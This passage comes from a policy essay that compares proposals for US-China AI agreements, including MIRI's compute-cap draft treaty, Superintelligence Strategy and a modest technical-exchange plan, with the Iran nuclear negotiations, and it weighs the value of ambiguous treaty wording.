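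The most basic difficulty is that governments have not agreed on what counts as dangerous AI. The 2015 negotiators could base their limits on breakout time because they knew roughly how much material a bomb needs. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to produce a model that could cause a catastrophe, and the danger may depend more on how people use the model than on compute. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a criminal exploit them. Enrichment plants are also dual-use, but inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to 3.67% or 90%, whereas the civilian and dangerous uses of an AI model may involve the same file.

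### How treaty proposals treat peaceful development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published the most detailed draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and track chips to prevent evasion.

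The draft treats as peaceful any development below the thresholds, along with continued use of existing applications that its drafters consider safe. A developer could look up whether a planned training run was legal, but the limit is very strict. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is about 20 times the draft's cap.

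Even so, better training methods would eventually undo a ban on large training runs. If training efficiency tripled each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would after five years match one of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today, or about twelve times the compute used to train GPT-4. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. This would close the gap in theory, but a research ban is much harder to define and check than a ban on large training runs, and a government that insists on an equal right to develop AI would find it the hardest part of the proposal to accept.

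The halt in the MIRI draft is meant to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Like the Security Council's suspension demands on Iran, and unlike the Joint Plan, it sets no date for resuming the work. But the draft would bind the United States and China alike, which would avoid some of the unequal treatment Iran complained about.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws more on nuclear deterrence than on nuclear treaties. It argues that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the project, and that governments should track advanced chips much as they track fissile material. States would remain free to build AI for their economies and to compete. But each government would decide for itself where competition ends and a bid for dominance begins. This ambiguity is dangerous because a government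 that misjudged the boundary could attack a project whose owner thought it legitimate, with no text or inspector to consult first.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make one of the more modest proposals, an exchange of technical methods with no negotiated limits. The two governments would discuss cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models. MacCarthy and Schonander also want each delegation to include both senior officials and technical experts, and they link the stalled Geneva talks of 2024 to the makeup of the delegations. Their plan needs no agreement on anyone's rights, and it comes closest to what the two governments have begun.

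### Whether ambiguity would help

Ambiguity could be worth trying if status were the main obstacle to an agreement. China might be willing to limit training but not to sign a text that made it look like a junior partner, and the United States might accept limits but not a declaration that its chip controls were illegitimate. A phrase such as "a mutually defined programme in each country" would let both sign. They could then put the numbers in an annex, as Israel and Jordan did for the water of the Yarmouk. The two governments use separate names for their AI dialogue, which shows that they can tolerate differences of this kind. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship can bear, which suggests that a text requiring agreement on principles would fail.

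The case against using such wording is stronger at present. The two governments disagree less about China's status than about who gets which chips and whether anyone will limit training. Wording alone cannot postpone decisions that officials and companies make every week. McGuire also notes that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so each government has a reason to keep training while diplomats work out what "practical limits" means. Bessent has said that American laboratories need to keep their lead. An ambiguous promise without an interim cap could make this worse by letting both governments claim that they had dealt with the problem.

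Negotiators who did agree on precise limits could protect both legal positions openly, following the Antarctic Treaty. A hypothetical clause might read:

> Nothing in this agreement recognises or denies a right to develop AI or to obtain equipment for doing so. No act or restraint under this agreement strengthens or weakens any party's position on these questions.

Such a clause would be easier for the United States and China to accept than a similar clause on enrichment would have been for Hassan Rouhani and Barack Obama in 2013. The United States does not deny that China may develop AI, so it would have no denial to retract. China's leaders have not made recognition of a right to AI the test of a successful negotiation, whereas Iran's leaders did so with enrichment. The clause's second sentence would also assure the United States that accepting one training limit created no general duty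 to accept others, and assure China that years of compliance would not count as consent to unequal treatment.

A Commerce Department official could not use the clause to decide whether to approve a shipment of chips. The parties would have to exclude export controls from the agreement, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, or write rules for them. Excluding them would please Washington, but Chen says China cares most about access to chips, so Beijing would have much less reason to sign.

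Easing export controls on chips would give China a reason to accept an agreement, much as sanctions relief did for Iran. Trump has suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. But chips, unlike the money Iran gained from sanctions relief, would directly increase China's capacity to train the models that the agreement was supposed to limit. The United States could safely offer them only if inspectors could check how China used them.
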